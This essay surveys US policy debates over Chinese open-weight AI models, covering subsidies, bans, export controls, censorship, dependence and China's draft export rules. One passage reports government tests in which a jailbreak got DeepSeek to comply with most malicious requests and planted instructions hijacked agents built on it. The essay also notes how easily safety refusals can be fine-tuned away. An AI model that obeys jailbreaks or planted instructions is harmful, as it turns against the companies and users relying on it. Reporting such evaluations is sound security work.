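Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that safety concerns justify public spending on American open models, because if the United States gives up on open models, people will use Chinese ones anyway, with whatever safeguards those happen to have. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. It would pay only for models that met the standards, so taxpayers would lose little if none did. He also suggests that federal agencies prefer secure American open models where they need to customise and host a model themselves, and that closed laboratories sell open-model developers the right to train on their models' outputs.

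A safer American model doesn't stop a criminal from choosing a Chinese one. Hedlin responds that the United States could share its safety methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, and that the two countries could more easily agree on common rules if both had leading open models. This depends on safeguards that users can't remove. Hedlin expects American researchers to develop them, but the leading open models still lack them.

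The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, proposes a trade that needs less public money. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including Chinese efforts to copy their models. Any laboratory that used this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation. The Institute says that developers choose Chinese models largely because American releases are one-offs they can't plan around. This explanation fits the period after April 2025, but Qwen caught up while Meta was still releasing models regularly. The plan also depends on how much the laboratories want the protection, since a company that fears losing its technology could decline it and release nothing.

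### Proposals for restricting Chinese models

Dunnmon argued in June 2026 for promoting American models while penalising Chinese firms' conduct. An obvious target is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In September three US security agencies accused six leading Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with their government's knowledge. But penalties can't remove the resulting models from machines that already have them, and the Nvidia letter warns against treating all distillation as theft, since developers routinely use it for legitimate purposes. Companies can also defend themselves. According to Zhou, Anthropic said its new defences had cut the amount of reasoning text others could extract from its models by 90% to 99%.

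The House committees would go further and bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a few waivers. They compare the situation to that of Huawei, whose cheap telecoms equipment Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The comparison supports acting early, but the committees point out that tracing a model's derivatives is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. A ban would also deprive compliant companies of a cheap product while doing nothing about attackers. The committees acknowledge that running a model on American servers already removes much of the risk of sending data to China.

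Export controls face a similar problem. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is a more promising chokepoint than published weights. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) describes a rule the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing. The rule may slow the development of future Chinese models but can't affect existing ones.

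In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes requiring safety tests for all models, whatever their country of origin. Critics reply that testing an open model is pointless because attackers can remove its safeguards afterwards. That is a good reason to test the model with its safeguards removed.

### Relying on closed models

The United States could also leave open models to China and rely on its lead in closed ones. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues that open weights discourage investment in the most advanced models. The International Center for Law & Economics disputes this and favours a mix of open and closed models. Ball has a point, since a company has less reason to spend billions on a model if a free one of similar quality appears a few months later. But the Chinese models will have that effect whether or not Americans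 release their own.

Closed models also don't suit every customer. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models because they can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones, and that stopping American open development would push them towards China. Customers of closed models can lose access suddenly, too. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreigner to use two of Anthropic's models. Khawam notes that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide.

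Both sides have a stake in the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain commercially from rules that burdened open models, and the Trump adviser David Sacks has warned that such rules could entrench the largest companies. On the other side, Nvidia wants to sell processors, and the ATOM Project's signatories include the head of Ai2 and a research director at Nvidia. The two sides also disagree less than it sometimes appears. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that both companies want regulators to focus on specific risks.

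### US rules at the end of 2026

American companies can still use Chinese open-weight models. Zhou found no general ban in mid-October, and on 20 November the House committees were still only recommending one for federal systems. The Pentagon has put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies and stopped contracting with it directly from 30 June, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba denies military ties. The ban on direct contracts doesn't obviously prevent a defence supplier from downloading Alibaba's Qwen models for free.

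Two proposals in Congress would close that gap. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence authorisation bill would ban models from ten named Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, throughout the Defense Department. The ban would also cover derivatives, including models fine-tuned, merged, compressed or distilled from a banned one. By mid-October the bill had passed the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House had passed its own version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

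The rule on derivatives could exclude many American products from defence work, because many American developers start from Chinese models. It would also give those developers a strong reason to switch to an American base model, perhaps stronger than any subsidy Congress has considered.

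## Does wide use of Chinese models give China influence?

Many supporters of American alternatives fear that the popularity of Chinese models gives China power over the people who use them. Commentators often call this soft power, the ability to influence others through attraction rather than force or payment. The term combines several claims that need different evidence. Free models might earn China goodwill and let its companies set technical defaults, or they might carry Chinese censorship into other countries' products. Users might also come to depend on China, which would give it leverage rather than soft power.

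### Goodwill and technical defaults

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, suggests that people who build on Chinese technology might come to view China more favorably. This is a guess, and a developer who picks Qwen because it fits on a laptop may never think about China.

The Chinese government clearly hopes its models will earn goodwill abroad. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of its World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, with access to models in place of loans. But China's leader, Xi Jinping, also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries, so governments had reasons to join that were unrelated to Qwen.

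A more concrete argument is that widely used models set defaults for everyone who builds on them. *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) predicts that the most widely used open models will determine which languages software handles well, which cultural assumptions it contains and whose technical choices others follow. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, warns that Chinese base models could shape the design, data formats and security of AI systems worldwide. Some Chinese scholars want this. Cheung and Wang quote the law professor Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese standards too, which he calls "using technology to carry rules".

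DeepSeek has changed how other companies build models. Luong credits R1 with popularising large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. But a company that copies a design has no obligation to the company that created it, and Llama's history suggests that a model doesn't remain the default choice. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief, says that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama and its architecture. They soon trained competitive models of their own, and developers elsewhere then switched from Llama to those. If Llama's popularity gave the United States little lasting influence, it isn't obvious why Qwen's would give China much more.

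### Censorship

Chinese developers must follow content rules from training data collection through fine-tuning to offer a model legally in China. Webster says the released weights therefore contain some political discipline, and downloading a model doesn't remove it. The developer's own hosted service is subject to further Chinese rules on censorship and monitoring. It also puts users' text under the company's control, possibly in China, where Meinhardt and colleagues warn the government could access it. A newspaper that runs Qwen on its own server avoids that risk, but the model may still give a slanted answer about Taiwan.

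The best-known test was run in September 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

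The security results were worse. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also used the models to run agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, and planted malicious instructions to divert them. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American models. The twelvefold figure measures this kind of hijacking, though Meinhardt and colleagues cite it as a measure of jailbreaking.

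Of these results, only the one on political narratives bears directly on Chinese influence. An agent that obeys planted instructions is dangerous to the company running it, but any criminal can exploit that weakness, and it gives Beijing no special access. Meinhardt and colleagues found no verified case of a deliberate backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a developer could trigger later, in an advanced AI system. NIST's figures are for DeepSeek, and Alibaba trains its models separately, so Qwen might do better or worse. A later analysis by the US and UK governments, which Webster cites, provides evidence about misuse rather than influence. It rated the hacking abilities of recent leading Chinese models well below those of the best American models, but found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

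Fine-tuning can remove much of the censorship. Meinhardt and colleagues write that various investigations found this fairly easy, which fits the low cost the House committees gave for removing a Zhipu model's safety refusals. Fine-tuning works best on behaviour that someone has noticed. A company can train a model to answer questions about Taiwan and then check the answers, but it can't check for slants it hasn't thought of, and it can't easily restore facts the developer left out of the training data.

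Most companies won't try to remove a Chinese model's political slant. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on its policy documents has no reason to retrain it on Chinese history, so any slant will probably remain. That hardly matters in an insurance product, but it would matter much more in a history tutor for schools or a program that summarises the news. Download counts don't show how many people use Chinese models for such things.

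*How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents American security reports as part of a campaign to frighten companies away from Chinese models without banning them. Some evidence supports this. In July 2026 Dean Ball wrote that there was no need to ban open source, because federal agencies could issue informal rules that created fear, uncertainty and doubt. But NIST's tests can be right even if the warnings are politically convenient, and a sceptical laboratory in any country can repeat them because the DeepSeek weights are public.

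### Dependence

Each downloaded copy of Qwen gives China much less control than a ChatGPT subscription gives the United States. The maker of a hosted model can raise the price, change how the model answers or cut off customers, as Anthropic did worldwide in June 2026. Alibaba can't do any of this to someone who has downloaded Qwen. The weights keep working, and the user can alter them. The Nvidia letter uses this as a general argument for open weights, which assure customers that they won't be locked into one provider.

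Users can still become dependent on the services that run the model. A September 2026 article in Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to poorer countries. Ethiopia needed years, and a rival Chinese supplier, to recover some bargaining power over its own network. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Huawei now markets DeepSeek as part of its cloud services in South Africa. A South African ministry that signed up would depend on Huawei much as if the model were closed, but the dependence would come from the cloud contract. The ministry could run the same weights on another company's servers, which is far easier than replacing a phone network.

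Control over future versions is a more serious source of leverage. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by consensusdrift, describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed their approach, 23 built at least partly on an existing open-weight model. The figures don't show how many of those models were Chinese, but Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen. If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, Singapore's model would gradually fall behind, as Airbnb's assistant would, and its developers would eventually have to adapt their data and software to a different base. Beijing could exploit this dependence by delaying releases or limiting them to friendly countries. The threat would be strong only if no good American or European models were available.

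Foreign use might also help Chinese industry. Luong describes two feedback loops. In one, developers around the world adapt Chinese models and publish the results, which others then improve. In the other, Chinese factories use the models and collect data for training better ones. The factory loop could matter a great deal for competition in robotics and manufacturing, but it would continue even if nobody outside China used Qwen. A foreign company that runs Qwen privately sends nothing back, which weakens the worldwide loop. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian research centre Takshashila, quotes a 2025 interview in which Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that open release did not help improve the base model, though it could bring in customers.

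The clearest gain is in cloud computing. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and Kotasthane and colleagues attribute a significant part of this to developers who build on Qwen and pay for Alibaba's servers. But customers in China could account for much of that growth. Chinese companies had made little progress abroad with consumer services. Luong cites an estimate that in August 2025 American chatbots received 93% of worldwide visits to the leading American and Chinese chatbots. In December ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek 451 million. Foreigners mostly use Chinese AI through open-weight models, which give their makers the least control.

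### How many American businesses use Chinese models?

In May 2025 Lambert observed that many companies would not use Chinese models, even on their own computers. Such a ban makes little sense as protection against spying, but a cautious legal department may not want to argue the point with customers or regulators.

Some well-known companies had changed their minds by the summer of 2026. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen for document-review work it had previously given to Anthropic's Claude. The legal software company Harvey, which counts OpenAI among its investors, built a new model on Kimi K3. Both companies sell to lawyers, who are usually careful about confidentiality, so these are stronger examples than a customer-service chatbot. They also fit the argument in the Brookings Institution podcast *Why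 Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026) that the models are popular because they offer about 90% of the capability of American models for a fraction of the price.

Spending data show a smaller change. Among businesses that pay for AI through the company Ramp, the share buying from services that host open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. Some of those customers will have used American open models. In July, 43.5% of the businesses paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI, and both shares were still rising. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) says three providers handle about 88% of the AI requests that large American companies' working products send to hosted models. Its author works for Reflection AI, which sells an alternative to those providers.

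These figures undercount businesses that download a model and run it themselves. Luong quotes a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz who estimated that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese base models. That estimate is hard to reconcile with these figures, even allowing for the undercount, but it is more believable if it refers only to start-ups that had already chosen an open model. American businesses are less reluctant to use Chinese models than Lambert found them in 2025, but Chinese models remain a small part of what they pay for.

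### Is influence the purpose?

Chinese companies have ordinary commercial reasons for releasing weights. Zhipu kept its main model closed in 2024 and changed course after DeepSeek released R1. Its product director, Li Zixuan, told an interviewer that open release made a company famous and brought in some paying business. He added that a Chinese company couldn't enter the American market any other way, because customers there wouldn't accept its hosted service. Cheung and Wang report this remark, which complicates the soft-power argument because Americans could use Zhipu's weights without trusting the company any more than before.

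Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, says that open models create demand for computing power to train and run AI, which Alibaba's cloud business can supply. A more disputed explanation is that Chinese companies release open models because they lack chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. A company without enough processors to serve millions of customers loses less by letting others run its model. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this explanation, pointing out that Alibaba has China's largest cloud and releases the most models, while smaller start-ups often tried to keep theirs closed. This shows that scarcity can't be the whole explanation, but it may still matter to a start-up such as Moonshot.

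Yang gave a simpler explanation in March 2024, before Moonshot opened its own models. He said that it would probably be irrational for a company with a leading model to give it away, and that laggards might do so to stir things up. If he was right, Chinese companies will release fewer of their best models as they catch up. Alibaba kept its strongest Qwen3.6 model for paying customers in 2026, though with Qwen3.8 it resumed releasing its largest models.

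Some of the Chinese government's motives for supporting open models are domestic. Cheung and Wang write that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their processors to published weights, and that ministries, banks and the armed forces can run the models offline without fear that a supplier will cut them off. Officials also contrast Chinese openness with American export controls when they court developing countries. But Meinhardt and colleagues find that DeepSeek had little or no direct state support before its V3 model attracted attention. Kotasthane and colleagues think the worldwide reaction to R1 showed the government how useful open models could be. Influence therefore looks more like a benefit Beijing noticed and then encouraged than the reason companies began releasing weights.

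### Will the models stay open?

The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes a Reuters report from July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The most restrictive option was to bar public release. In a speech later that month, Xi called for more open source and for early-warning and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

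Chinese legal scholars had already suggested ways to combine the two. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of basic models would only have to file with a regulator. Advanced models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and models relevant to national security would normally stay closed. In August, Cheung and Wang thought the idea was gaining support.

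Webster expected officials to restrict releases only when risks they couldn't reduce outweighed the economic and diplomatic benefits. He noted that the American lead gave officials time to see what went wrong in the United States first. Kotasthane and colleagues predicted that restrictions would begin around late 2028.

On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that it would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports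 of technology for finding security flaws. But according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), anything already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licences.

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington research centre CNAS, treats the draft as a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its long support for open weights. In practice, Beijing was fairly permissive at first. Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement. According to a state-linked account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them abroad. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 weights became public at about the same time. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Beijing doesn't appear to have issued final rules by early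 December.

The draft exempts websites, apps and other hosted services, even when they run a controlled model. If Beijing later made weights harder to release, foreign users would have to use a Chinese hosted service, which gives its maker far more control, or switch to someone else's model. Judging by Li's experience, many Americans would switch. Tighter rules could therefore leave China with fewer foreign users but more influence over those who stayed.

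Chinese developers' need for revenue may limit the openness of their models sooner than regulation does. DeepSeek lost 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026 on revenue of 475 million yuan (about $71 million). Nolan reports that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from services based on Kimi K3. Those talks were at an early stage in August, and the companies had yet to agree on access to data or on how to audit the amount of text processed. Alibaba has also sought a share of revenue from companies that host its largest Qwen3.8 models for others. Such terms would give the Chinese developer regular income and some knowledge of how much people used its model, which ordinary downloads do not provide.
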